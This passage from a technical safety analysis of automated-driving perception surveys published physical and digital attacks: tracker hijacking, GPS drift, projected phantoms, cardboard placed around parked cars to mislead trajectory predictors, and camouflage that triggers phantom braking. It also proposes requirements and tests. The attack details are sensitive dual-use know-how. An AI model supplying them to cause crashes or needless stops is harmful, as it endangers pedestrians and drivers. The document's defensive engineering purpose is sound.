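Some production cars keep a sign in memory for much longer than a tracker would. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four still had the sign in memory after a minute and dropped it only after passing its location.

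To estimate the effect on attacks, they divide the approach into m segments, each long enough for the car to store a sign. If the attack succeeds in segment i with probability fᵢ, then

P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − fₘ)

With five segments and a 50 percent chance in each, an attack succeeds 3 percent of the time at hiding a sign and 97 percent of the time at faking one. Under this formula, the average success rates of three published hiding attacks fell from about 48–87 percent to 5–45 percent. The formula again assumes that the segments are independent. If the same lighting decides the outcome in every segment, the chance of hiding the sign stays at 50 percent.

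The tests on cars are weak evidence that memory stops attacks. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two succeeded every time, hiding stop signs from a car model that keeps them in memory, while no attack worked on the only model without this memory. Wang and colleagues suggest memory as one major factor in the low success rate, but the attack patterns were built on other networks and may not have transferred to the cars. The cars also drove at only 5 mph.

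Past detections of a pedestrian are less useful than those of a sign because the pedestrian moves. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 2.8 m in two seconds, which is enough to get from the kerb into the car's path.

### Hijacking a track

An attacker must hide an object for R frames in a row to erase it from a tracker that is already following it. Jia and colleagues calculate that when R is 60, the attack must succeed in more than 98 percent of frames. That figure doesn't apply to a patch that hides a pedestrian from the moment they come into view, because the tracker has no earlier detections to carry forward.

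Jia and colleagues found a faster way to make the tracker lose an object. In tracker hijacking, the attacker removes the object's real box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the same object and estimates that the object is moving sideways.

In the running example, the pedestrian's box is about 14 pixels wide at 60 m. Suppose the tracker matches a detection to its prediction if the area the two boxes share is at least 0.3 of the area they cover together. A false box 7 pixels to the side scores 7/21, or 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. Seven pixels correspond to 25 cm at that distance, which over a tenth of a second implies a speed of 2.5 m/s. If the filter adopts that speed in full, it predicts a box 14 pixels from the real one in the next frame. The real detection no longer overlaps the prediction, so the tracker treats the pedestrian as a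 new object and starts counting again.

Jia and colleagues tested hijacking by digitally editing 20 clips of recorded driving, which they chose as suitable from a random sample of 100. Hijacking took two to three frames on average. With three attacked frames it worked nearly every time, while hiding the object worked at most 25 percent of the time.

If a hijack and the confirmation of a new track take six frames in total, the car loses the pedestrian for 0.6 s. The car then hits her at about 36 km/h if the planner has waited until she is 23 m away to brake, but it has time to recover if braking starts at 50 m. The same method can cause phantom braking when the attacker makes a parked car seem to move into the lane. The false track persists until the tracker deletes it.

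Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ControlLoc*, turned hijacking into a physical attack with a printed patch about 74 cm square on the back of a car. They found that Jia and colleagues' objective, which sums the terms for erasing one box and creating another, often failed because the terms conflicted. ControlLoc first makes the false box appear and the real one vanish, then adjusts the false box's position. It succeeded in 98.1 percent of tests on recorded driving and needed 2.8 frames on average.

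With the printed patch on a real car, the attack worked in 77.5 percent of videos filmed in and on top of a parking garage. Ma and colleagues then fed the resulting track positions into Apollo in a simulator. The simulated car made needless emergency stops in 91 percent of runs and collided in 71 percent. The combined rate was 81.3 percent. The attacker needed full knowledge of the detector but not of the tracker.

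In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer attack that needs no sudden jump in the box's position. It uses a fixed pattern on the body of a vehicle. As the automated car approaches, its viewing angle changes, which makes the detector's error grow from frame to frame. On average, the box was 0.12 m, then 0.29 m and then 0.52 m from its correct position. The tracker registers this as a vehicle cutting in, and the planner brakes.

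Ju and colleagues tested 220 scenarios from nuScenes, a real-world driving dataset, by adding the pattern to the images digitally and simulating the rest of the driving software. On scenarios they had not used to design the pattern, it caused hard braking in 55 or 62 percent of cases on average, depending on the tracker, predictor and planner. The highest rate, 87.5 percent, comes from a group of only eight scenarios that they used both to design the pattern and to test it. Patterns designed for one detector barely worked on another, and nobody has yet shown the effect with a painted vehicle.

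An attacker can confuse a tracker even when every detection is correct. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which one person or vehicle moves close to another and changes speed, so that the tracker swaps their identities. The attack worked in every simulated test against a simple tracker, and in up to 45 percent of real-world trials with movements a person could perform. The swap gives the predictor a false history. Other attacks target the predictor directly.

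Newer trackers replace the Kalman filter with a network that passes its memory of each object from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this smooths out isolated errors but lets corrupted memory persist. These trackers also have a limited number of slots for objects, so an attacker can fill them with false tracks and leave no room for real people. On recordings of pedestrians, the attacks increased identity switches more than tenfold, but the researchers only simulated the physical versions, which use sound or electromagnetic interference to disturb the camera.

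### What a tracking requirement may assume

Like the camera network's requirement, the tracker's should specify a pattern of detections. In simulations described in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. For the running example, engineers could write:

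*If the camera network detects a pedestrian in at least 3 of 5 consecutive frames, the tracker shall confirm her by the last of those frames and keep her through any later gap of up to 6 frames. An object that the network no longer detects shall not cause braking for more than 0.6 s.*

Engineers then need a justified way to infer errors over a sequence from errors in single frames. *The missing link* (2021) proposes stating this inference explicitly in the safety argument and allowing it to change with conditions such as rain. Measurements might justify treating frames as nearly independent under ordinary noise. For an attack, engineers can instead use the counting bound or measure the share of approaches that fail.

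Averaging ten independent position errors of 0.5 m leaves an error of about 0.16 m, but averaging ten equal shifts in the same direction leaves all 0.5 m. A steadily growing shift, whether from camouflage or from false positions sent by radio, looks like movement, and a check for sudden jumps may miss it. The monitor in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) caught over 95 percent of brief position errors larger than 0.4 m in one scenario, but became less effective as errors lasted longer.

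Testers should therefore try at least three kinds of error on recorded approaches: detection gaps of different lengths, a box that jumps as far as the tracker will accept for one to three frames, and a box that drifts slowly. They should introduce each error at the distance where it does the most harm, then repeat the tests with a parked car beside the lane to check for phantom braking.

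## What map and plausibility checks can and cannot carry

A tracker compares an object with its own recent past, while plausibility checks compare it with what engineers know about roads and physical objects, such as where the stop signs are, how tall people are and how fast they move. Most of these checks start from an object that the detector has reported, so they mainly protect against phantom braking. Such checks can't help when a patch hides a pedestrian completely, because the detector reports no object to check.

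### Stored signs and lanes

Many automated cars carry a detailed map of lanes, crossings and traffic signs. When the camera system detects a stop sign, the software can check the map for it. If the map shows no such sign within a few metres, the detection may be false.

If the planner then follows the map, the car avoids braking for a false sign but ignores real temporary signs put up at roadworks since the map was made. If it follows the camera, the check achieves nothing. As a compromise, the car could brake for an unmapped sign at no more than 0.15 g, the threshold in the phantom-braking goal. But stopping from 50 km/h at that rate takes about 66 m, so a car that first recognised a real stop sign from 45 m away would pass it at 28 km/h.

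A map can show a crossing, which is a reason to slow down before anyone is visible, but it can't show whether a pedestrian is present. Engineers should not use it to reject a detection of a pedestrian in an unlikely place, because a driver whose car has broken down may be walking along a motorway.

### When the map or the car's position is wrong

Some cars use a network to map lane lines, road edges and crossings from sensor data as they drive. Such a map can include new roadworks, but attackers can corrupt it. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack using near-infrared light, which cameras record but people barely notice. The researchers found that when an attack distorts one road edge, the network can often recover the road's shape from another, so they disturbed several points together. In experiments on nuScenes, the attack lowered the map's average precision by only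 3 to 9 percentage points, but the share of cases where the car could not reach its goal rose by 25 to 28 points, and the share of unsafe planned paths rose by 19 to 20 points. Engineers therefore can't judge the danger from the map's accuracy score alone. An earlier attack, in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), needed only a flashlight or a patch beside an asymmetric stretch of road.

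A map built from camera images is also a poor check on the camera, because one lamp could disturb both the map and the detector.

A stored map avoids that problem, but the car must know its own position to use it. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars typically find their position from satellite signals or by matching sensor data to the map, and they rely heavily on combining several sensors. *Drift with Devil* (Shen and colleagues, 2020) showed that this combination can fail even when an attacker falsifies only the satellite signals. In tests on six recordings of real sensor data, the attack succeeded at least 97 percent of the time when the aim was to send the car off the road, and at least 91.3 percent when the aim was to send it into oncoming traffic.

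*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes an attacker who first shifts the satellite position sideways by, for example, 0.5 m, waits until the car has drifted by more than 0.3 m, and then multiplies the shift by 1.2 every second. At that rate, the false satellite position is 3.5 m off, about the width of a lane, after 11 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers about 150 m.

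If the car's estimated position follows the false signal, the sign check uses the wrong location. The error can also affect both vehicle-level goals directly. If the planner uses the map to decide who is in the car's path, a 3.5 m shift can make a pedestrian in the lane appear to be on the pavement, or the reverse. The 2023 paper proposes lane detection as a defence. Comparing the estimated position with the lane markings in the camera image can expose a false satellite signal, but not if the attacker also shifts the markings the camera detects.

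### Shadows in LiDAR data

A solid object can cast a long, empty shadow in LiDAR data. If the LiDAR sits 2 m above the road, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 10 m away hides the next 57 m of ground. A spoofed pedestrian does not block the beams, so echoes may still come from the ground behind it. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) describes a detector that looks for this inconsistency. Rejecting objects without a proper shadow can prevent phantom braking, and searching for shadows without objects can help with missed detections.

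The tests used false objects 5 to 8 m ahead of the car, and the detector tended to miss the ones in areas where the LiDAR data was already empty. It also flagged some real objects because larger objects behind them produced echoes inside their shadows. A pedestrian in front of a lorry could trigger the same false alarm, and software that deletes every flagged object would then remove a real person from the car's detections.

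### Size and position on the road

On a level road, one camera image is enough to estimate the height of an object standing on the ground:

h = H × p / y

An object's height can be estimated as Hp/y, where H is the camera's height above the road, p is the height of the object's box in pixels, and y is the distance in pixels from the horizon down to the bottom of the box. With the camera at 1.5 m, the pedestrian in the running example is 47 pixels tall at 60 m and her feet are 42 pixels below the horizon, which gives a height of 1.7 m. A person in an advertisement whose feet are above the horizon can't be standing on the road. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a related monitor that learns the usual box sizes for each part of the image.

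Rejecting objects of impossible size helps to prevent phantom braking, but a small tilt of the car can make the size estimate badly wrong at long range. If the car's nose tips up or down by one degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the horizon moves by 29 pixels in the image. A distant pedestrian then appears to be 1.0 m or 5.6 m tall, depending on the direction of the tilt. At 23 m, the estimates are 1.3 m and 2.3 m.

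The check can also accept an object whose estimated distance is wrong. Suppose a parked car hides the lowest 70 cm of a pedestrian 20 m away. If the software treats the bottom of the visible part as her feet, it calculates a plausible height of 1.9 m but places her 37.5 m away.

### Pictures that pass for objects

The newest flat-picture attack uses pictures that look three-dimensional from one viewpoint. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports success rates of 50 to 100 percent in evening and night scenes at distances of 4 to 7 m. If a picture works only at that range, a car at 50 km/h has little time to react. Even if it brakes immediately at 6 m/s² from 7 m away, it slows by only about 12 km/h before reaching the picture. The danger is greater if the tracker keeps the phantom object after the car reaches the picture.

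The height check limits what a picture on the road can imitate. Nothing lying flat on a level road can appear above the horizon, but the head of a person taller than the camera's mounting height does. An attacker could still imitate a child 1.1 m tall, but the drawing would have to stretch 16.5 m along the road to look right from 6 m away.

The best-known demonstrations on production cars are older. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla Model X on cruise control. The car slowed from 29 to 23 km/h, although it also had a forward-facing radar. That 6 km/h drop is within the 15 km/h limit in the running example. In another test, a stop sign appeared for half a second in a roadside-style advertisement on a television screen, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. *bAdvertisement* (2022) hid a speed-limit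 sign in a printed advertisement, exploiting the fact that a Mobileye 630 PRO driver-assistance unit ignored the sign's colour and surroundings.

Nassi and colleagues also built GhostBusters, a detector for false signs. Four small networks separately examine a sign's surroundings, surface, brightness and apparent depth, and a fifth combines their findings. It caught 99.4 percent of projected signs, with a threshold chosen to give no false alarms in the test. It cut the attack's average success rate from about 90 percent to under 1 percent when used with seven sign detectors. GhostBusters took 1.2 milliseconds per sign.

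These results are less conclusive than they look. The test set had 5,108 images. Even if all of them had shown real signs, finding no false alarms would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only false-alarm rates above about one in 1,700. The images of real signs came from night driving, and the tests did not cover phantom pedestrians. GhostBusters withstood eight white-box attacks much better than its individual networks did. But those networks all use the same camera image, so testers should also try a joint attack whose objective includes a term for each network.

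### Movement within physical limits

Software can reject movement that no real object could make. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PhySense*, estimate an object's acceleration from three successive positions:

a = r² × (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁)

where r is the number of frames per second. In the hijacking example, the attacker moved the pedestrian's box 25 cm sideways in one frame. At ten frames a second, this makes a person standing still appear to accelerate at 25 m/s², which is impossible. But an ordinary error of 10 cm in the middle position gives an apparent acceleration of 20 m/s². A limit that reliably catches the hijack would therefore reject many real pedestrians unless the software smoothed the positions over more frames. A false position that drifts by 5 cm in every frame shows no acceleration at all.

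An older system, from *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), uses motion to predict which objects should appear in the LiDAR data and flags those that do not fit. It caught 91 to 98 percent of spoofed cars, depending on the measure. The paper left to future work attacks that last several frames and better methods for smaller objects. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also has no earlier track, so deleting flagged objects can prevent phantom braking but cause a missed detection.

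### Class and behaviour

A network that labels the car ahead as a pedestrian may make the vehicle brake hard on a motorway. If it labels a pedestrian as something harmless, the vehicle may hit that person. Comparing an object's label with its behaviour can expose both errors, but only if the detector still reports the object.

In the most useful recent example, which comes from harbours, *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) proposed comparing a boat's class in a camera image with its motion on radar. An attacker can disguise the boat but still has to move it towards the target. In tests that combined simulated attacks with recorded boat tracks, a check on how fast the boat approached the target flagged 94 to 95 percent of direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats that appeared recreational. A check on speed alone flagged 12 percent. The two checks together falsely flagged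 4.9 percent of all harmless boats and 12.3 percent of harmless recreational ones. The tracks came from boats' own position reports rather than real radar, and a road vehicle would need different rules. But with this design, an attacker who controls only the camera image cannot also falsify the motion.

Checks that take both the label and the motion from the camera are much weaker. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, attacked camera drones that follow a person. A printed umbrella made the tracker's box shrink, so the drone flew closer. They then changed the attack so that the boxes also moved plausibly:

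| Consistency check | Original attacks flagged | Adaptive attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, which compares an object's class with its track | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES, which also examines body parts and pose | 88.8% | 52.4% |

In tests on drone trackers, VOGUES raised an alarm for an ordinary umbrella in 66.3 percent of cases, more often than for the adaptive attack. PercepGuard is designed to catch wrong labels, but this attack changes the bounding box and leaves the label alone. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports a similar weakness on a driving dataset, where PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 scenes with slightly shifted boxes.

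PercepGuard's original results, from 2023, were much better. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a network to infer an object's class from its sequence of bounding boxes and raise an alarm if the detector's label differed. In road tests, it caught 43 of 45 attacks made with a screen or projector, and its false-alarm rate on recorded driving was about 5 percent. Adaptive patches lowered the detection rate on those recordings to 86 percent, and an attacker who could alter more than half the image lowered it to 42 percent.

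Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed helped in simulation, as long as the attacker could not falsify them:

| Sensors the attacker controls | Adaptive attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 98% |
| Camera and the car's speed sensor | 85% |
| All three | 73% |

PhySense combines more evidence: size, surface texture, movement and how nearby objects react. It detected over 99 percent of wrong labels on recorded and simulated drives and took about 37 milliseconds. On nuScenes, it changed about 5 percent of correct labels to wrong ones. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, and 12, 7 and 0 percent of the resulting patterns got past it at least once. These patterns were found by trial and error, and the designers acknowledge that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better. They also warn that attacks on the sensors could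 mislead the system.

### When to credit a plausibility check

Engineers should count a check as protection only against attacks that do not reach the data it relies on. For a printed patch, they can count comparing camera labels with radar motion, but they should not count comparing camera labels with camera bounding boxes until testers have tried adaptive patches against the labels and boxes together. A map check also needs a limit on the car's position error and a separate safeguard that enforces this limit under satellite spoofing.

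The allocation must also set a time limit for the check. In the FlyTrap tests, PercepGuard used the last ten frames, which take one second in the running example. If the car starts braking after three frames, it has slowed by about 15 km/h by the time the check finishes. If it waits for the check, it travels another 10 m towards a pedestrian who may be real. The car has room to wait if she is visible from 60 m, but not if she is visible only from 30 m, because it then has just five frames to confirm her.

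A requirement for a check on flat pictures could read:

*For any printed or projected picture up to an agreed size, the check shall prevent automatic braking above 0.15 g from taking more than 15 km/h off the car's speed. It shall not delete a real pedestrian in the car's path, or delay her confirmation until she is less than 23 m away.*

Testers should try to violate the first sentence with adaptive pictures, and the second with real situations that look implausible: a person in front of a lorry, a person whose legs are hidden behind a parked car, a wheelchair user, and someone walking on a steep hill. If the check deletes any of these people, engineers can have it request evidence from another sensor instead of deleting the detection, but they must then include that sensor's response time in the delay.

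## Attacks on trajectory prediction and motion planning

A car that detects, tracks and labels a pedestrian correctly can still hit her, or brake needlessly, if it predicts her path wrongly. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction with position errors small enough to pass the plausibility checks.

### How a small drift becomes a predicted collision

A trajectory predictor takes each object's recent positions as input, often with its heading and a map. On the nuScenes dataset, for example, the network usually receives four positions half a second apart and predicts the next twelve. Many networks output several possible paths, each with a probability. If one of these paths would bring another road user to the same place as the car at the same time, the planner slows the car or changes its course.

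The simplest predictor assumes constant velocity. If x is the latest position and v the estimated velocity, the predicted position τ seconds ahead is

x(τ) = x + v·τ

If an attack shifts an object's reported position sideways by another 0.1 m in every frame, at ten frames a second the object appears to move sideways at 1 m/s. After five frames its reported position is only 0.5 m off, but its predicted position three seconds ahead is off by 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 3.5 m, about the width of a lane.

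Random errors of the same size do much less harm. If ten positions have independent errors of about 0.1 m and the software fits a straight line through them, the estimated velocity is typically wrong by only 0.11 m/s.

In the running example, suppose the pedestrian is standing on the pavement, 3 m from the edge of the car's path. Given a false drift of 1 m/s towards the road, the predictor predicts that she will enter the path after 3 seconds and, if the path is 2 m wide, leave it after 5. The car would arrive after 4.3 seconds, so the planner brakes to avoid a collision even though she is standing still. If she is instead walking towards the road, a false drift in the opposite direction can cancel out her real movement, and the predictor then predicts that she will stay on the pavement.

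### Another car on a crafted path

An attacker can mislead the predictor without touching any sensor, by driving a car in an unusual way nearby. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, altered recorded paths by up to 1 m to make the predictions as wrong as possible. They tested three networks on three sets of traffic recordings. The average prediction error rose by 167 percent, and 62 percent of the attacks moved the predicted path by more than half a lane on average. On one set of city recordings, tightening the limit from 1 m to 0.2 m reduced that share from 54 to 27 percent. With the limit kept at 1 m, sustaining the attack for three seconds reduced it from 54 to 22 percent.

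In one case, a car driving alongside the automated car appeared to be about to change lanes, and the planner commanded braking at 12 m/s², twice the rate assumed for firm braking in the running example. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the attack in a simulator running Apollo 6.0.

Some of the earlier crafted paths were impossible to drive. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *AdvDO* that Zhang and colleagues had taken their limits from the recordings, where measured accelerations exceed 20 m/s², though a top sports car can reach about 10 m/s². With corrected limits, the older attack raised one network's average error only from 1.83 to 1.88 m. Cao and colleagues instead optimised the attacking car's acceleration and steering, using a simple model of how a car moves, and raised the error to 3.39 m.

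They then connected the predictor to two planners in 150 scenarios. One followed rules that kept it in the middle of the lane, and the other used model predictive control, which optimises the path over the next few seconds:

| Planner | Collisions, one fixed 6-second plan | Collisions, new plan every 0.5 s | Left the road, fixed plan | Left the road, new plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 26 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
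| Model predictive control | 10 | 7 | 43 | 23 |

Frequent replanning compensated for some of the errors. The other road users replayed recorded movements and could not react, which probably inflated the collision counts. The attacker also knew in advance how everyone nearby would move, which a real driver would not know.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) also required that the attacking car could still complete its intended manoeuvre after the altered approach. They used 1,024 left turns that 16 people had driven in a simulator. Attacks that moved positions freely raised the average prediction error from 0.12 to 4.05 m, but needed average accelerations of over 30 m/s². When the controls and the future path had to be realistic, the error was only 0.25 m. These results are a good reason to distrust large error figures from attacks that nobody has checked against the limits of a real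 car.

A second attack by Schumann and colleagues remained effective under realistic controls. The attacker approaches almost normally, typically within 7 cm of a recorded path, and then turns into the automated car. About 72 percent of these paths led to a collision, but only about 2 percent of the network's predictions included one. The test did not include a planner, but the network made each prediction when the automated car could only just stop before the intersection. More training is unlikely to solve this, because nearly the same approach can precede a safe turn or a deliberate crash.

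The newest attack, *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), needs less information about the network. It uses only a yes-or-no answer to whether a path achieves the attacker's aim, such as making a car that is going straight appear to turn. It starts with a heavily altered path that works and moves it towards the original in small steps, rejecting any step that makes the attack fail. With up to 1,000 queries per scenario, it succeeded in 76 to 81 percent of cases against networks that don't use a map and in 41 percent against one that does. An attacker can't repeat a traffic situation 1,000 times on the street, so the attack still requires a copy of the network or a similar one. Li and colleagues did not test its effect on a planner.

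### Objects beside a parked car

In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou and colleagues object that a driver would struggle to follow a computed path precisely, and that the attack may fail if the automated car changes speed. Their attacker instead places pieces of cardboard around a parked car. The extra LiDAR echoes distort the car's bounding box, usually moving it by less than 1 m but sometimes reversing its heading. The predictor may then expect the parked car to pull out.

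The attack exploits the predictor's reliance on the latest frame. Altering only that frame reduced the average distance between the parked car's predicted path and the automated car's planned path from 6.3 m to 2.7 m. The attacker therefore chooses one point on the road and designs the parked car's detected bounding box to be most misleading when the automated car gets there, whatever its speed. A first search finds bounding box errors that work at many speeds, and a second finds cardboard positions that produce those errors.

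In 100 nuScenes scenes, up to 63 percent of the predicted paths crossed the automated car's plan. No cars collided, although the paper calls this figure a collision rate. With a smaller search, more than half of the resulting plans included sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

The researchers also tested the attack with a real LiDAR-equipped car at 5 and 10 km/h. Two A3-sized sheets on tripods changed its planned path substantially in 18 of 20 trials, whereas randomly placed sheets never did. Moving each sheet by 10 cm reduced the success rate to three trials in five, and a shift of 30 cm reduced it to one in five. The researchers fed the recorded data into the driving software afterwards, so the trials do not show how long the car would have braked.

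Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect fades once the car passes the chosen point, which makes the phantom-braking goal harder to reach. Braking at 6 m/s² for a single frame slows the car by only 2 km/h, far less than the 15 km/h limit. An attacker would need a longer deception, or a planner that keeps braking after the danger seems to have passed.

### Errors chosen to make the planner fail

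In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) bypassed the sensors and searched the planner's list of objects for errors that would cause a collision. They tested one planner that optimises its path and another that follows a lane and keeps its distance. Before the attack, they modelled the typical errors of a camera-LiDAR detector and tuned the system until it avoided collisions under 100 random samples of those errors in each of five scenarios.

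The search first deletes each surrounding vehicle in turn to find out which ones matter. For each of those, it finds the shortest gap in detection that still causes a collision. It then restores some of the missing detections and adds small errors in position and orientation, keeping a change only if the perception score improves and the car still crashes. When the score penalised long gaps, the search found these collisions:

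| Scenario | Missed detections | Successful detections | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 1 | 383 | 0.12 m |
| Overtaking a stopped vehicle | 2 | 339 | 0.21 m |
| Right turn | 6 | 807 | 0.14 m |
| Following a car that overtakes | 35 | 674 | 0.05 m |
| Following a car in the lane | 63 | 410 | 0.55 m |

Most of the errors they found scored better on standard perception measures than 99 percent of the detector's ordinary results, so an engineer who looked only at the scores would have thought the detector was working unusually well.

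The planner passed the random tests because these failures need a particular combination of errors at a particular time. Some of the attacks shifted successive positions so that the tracker followed them away from the real vehicle. If each error is equally likely to point left or right, the chance that 20 in a row point left is about one in a million, so 100 random runs will almost certainly miss that sequence. Even for ordinary errors, 100 runs without a collision rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

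The same rarity limits the attack. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the sequences they had found, collisions quickly became less common. Someone with a patch or a laser may not be able to control the errors precisely enough, and the study did not try to produce them physically. Its scenarios involved only cars. Still, a limit on average position error is not enough to protect a planner. The simulation method of Singh and colleagues does not search for the worst case, but it could be combined with a search like this one, which starts from a crash and works back towards good perception.

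### Training, smoothing and limits on movement

Adversarial training also works for predictors, with some changes. Many predictors draw random samples to produce several possible paths, and this randomness makes the gradients less useful for finding attacks. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) replaced the samples with the most likely one while generating attacks, and trained on both clean and attacked paths. Compared with ordinary training, this improved performance by 46 percent under attack and worsened it by 3 percent on clean data. In tests with a planner, it eliminated the serious accidents the attacks had caused.

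Results like these depend on the attacks used in training. In *AdvDO*, training on the older, partly undrivable paths worked much worse than training on realistic ones. Against the cardboard attack, extra training only reduced the share of predicted paths that crossed the car's plan from 40 to 35 percent.

Smoothing the positions before prediction removes the sudden changes in acceleration that many crafted paths contain. When Zhang and colleagues combined smoothing with random variations in the training data, prediction error fell by 26 percent under attack but rose by 11 percent in normal traffic. In the lane-change case, their defence reduced the braking from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still firm. Smoothing does not remove a steady drift, because the moving average of a straight line has the same slope. It also delays the response to a pedestrian who actually steps out.

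A kinematic limit rejects movements that a vehicle could not make. Lou and colleagues limit how far a car's heading can change between frames:

Δh = v·Δt·tan(θ)/L

Here v is the car's speed, Δt the time between frames, θ the largest steering angle and L the distance between the axles. With θ = 1 radian and L = 2.5 m, a car moving at 5 m/s can turn by at most 18 degrees in a tenth of a second, so a sudden reversal must be a false detection. The check caught 44.5 percent of the cardboard attacks and reduced the share of crossing paths from 40 to 25 percent. Running the detector five times with random parts switched off reduced that share to 18 percent but required much more computation.

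None of these limits rules out a pedestrian who appears to start walking at 1 m/s, because people often do that. A limit on the total position error helps more. If the software calculates velocity from the first and last positions in a window of W seconds, and no position is wrong by more than E, the velocity can be wrong by at most 2E/W. With E = 0.2 m and W = 1 s, that is 0.4 m/s. Another sensor has to enforce the limit E, and a longer window makes the car slower to detect real movement.

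### A collision check without learned prediction

A separate check can ignore the predictor and calculate where a person could be from how fast people move. At 50 km/h, the car must start its stopping sequence 23 m from the pedestrian. If it carried on, it would reach her in 1.7 seconds, enough time for her to walk 2.3 m or, at 3 m/s, to run 5 m. To rule out a collision with anyone who might walk into the road, the car would have to slow down for everybody within 2.3 m of its path, which could be nearly everyone on a street with narrow pavements.

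A narrower check brakes only for people already in the vehicle's path. It protects a pedestrian standing in the road, even if the predictor wrongly forecasts that she will leave, but it brakes too late for someone who steps out 15 m ahead.

A reasonable compromise is to let the planner brake at up to 0.15 g, which the phantom-braking goal allows, while a person is still outside the path. Two seconds of this braking slows the car from 50 to about 39 km/h and shortens its stopping distance from 23 to 15 m. The car brakes harder once the person enters the path. A false prediction can therefore slow the car but can't make it brake hard, although an attacker may still exploit this early braking.

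This check needs position data that the attack does not affect. If a pedestrian is 60 m ahead and 3 m to the side, walking sideways at 1 m/s changes the approach speed measured by radar by only 0.05 m/s, so radar speed is nearly useless against a false sideways drift. It is more useful against the cardboard attack, because a parked car that pulls out moves mainly along the road.

### Driving systems trained as one network

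A vehicle that drives with a single network has no separate predictor or planner to test. Vision-language-action models are a recent kind of single network that also takes written instructions, and some output written explanations of their driving decisions. Sadeghi and colleagues exclude single-network systems from their method, which needs a list of objects to alter.

Some attacks are probably easier to design against a single end-to-end network than against a conventional system of separate modules. Lou and colleagues found gradients hard to use across a conventional system because some steps between its modules are not differentiable. In a network trained end to end, an attacker with white-box access can often follow the gradient from the brake command back to the pixels of a patch. A visual encoder turns images into features, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied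 AI*, a survey of over 500 papers, that weaknesses in a shared encoder spread to everything that uses those features. If the encoder is publicly available, an attacker can start designing an attack without access to the car.

If a network outputs only a driving path, engineers can't require three detections in five frames, or delete the pedestrian from an object list to see whether the car still stops. Some networks also output boxes or explanations, but a correct box doesn't prove that the path takes the pedestrian into account, and one adversarial patch may corrupt both. A check that reads only these outputs should get no credit until testers have attacked the boxes and the path together.

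Engineers can still place requirements at the network's outer boundaries. They can require checks on the sensor data before it enters. They can also treat the network as one safeguard and measure the share of whole approaches that fail under the worst patch. And they can give a separate channel, with its own sensors and software, the authority to brake:

*Whatever path and speed the driving network requests, the separate channel shall stop the car before it touches a pedestrian in its path who has been in plain view from at least 60 m.*

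If an attack defeats the network, only the separate channel is then left to meet the pedestrian goal. As with any two channels, letting it veto the network's braking would give up some of that protection. The network must therefore meet its own share of the phantom-braking goal, and testers can measure that share only by attacking the complete network and recording how much speed the car loses.

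## How cautious braking makes phantom objects more useful to an attacker

A planner can reduce its risk of hitting someone by braking on weaker evidence. The same change lets an attacker stop the car with a less convincing fake, or even with a real but harmless object.

### The braking threshold

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that an object in the car's path is real. Let C_m be the cost of failing to brake for a real object and C_p the cost of braking for nothing. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_p, and carrying on has an expected cost of p·C_m. Braking is the cheaper choice when

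p > C_p / (C_p + C_m)

If failing to brake for a real object is 99 times as bad as braking needlessly, and braking always prevents the collision, the car should brake whenever the probability that the object is real exceeds 1 percent.

To find out what an attacker has to fake, let Λ be how many times likelier the sensor evidence is when an object is there than when it isn't. Bayes' rule gives

odds after the evidence = odds before × Λ

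If one stretch of road in 100,000 has a pedestrian in the car's path, the evidence must multiply odds of about 1 to 100,000 up to the threshold:

| Cost of a miss relative to needless braking | Braking threshold | Λ needed to make the car brake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100,000 |
| 9 | 10% | 11,000 |
| 99 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 100 |

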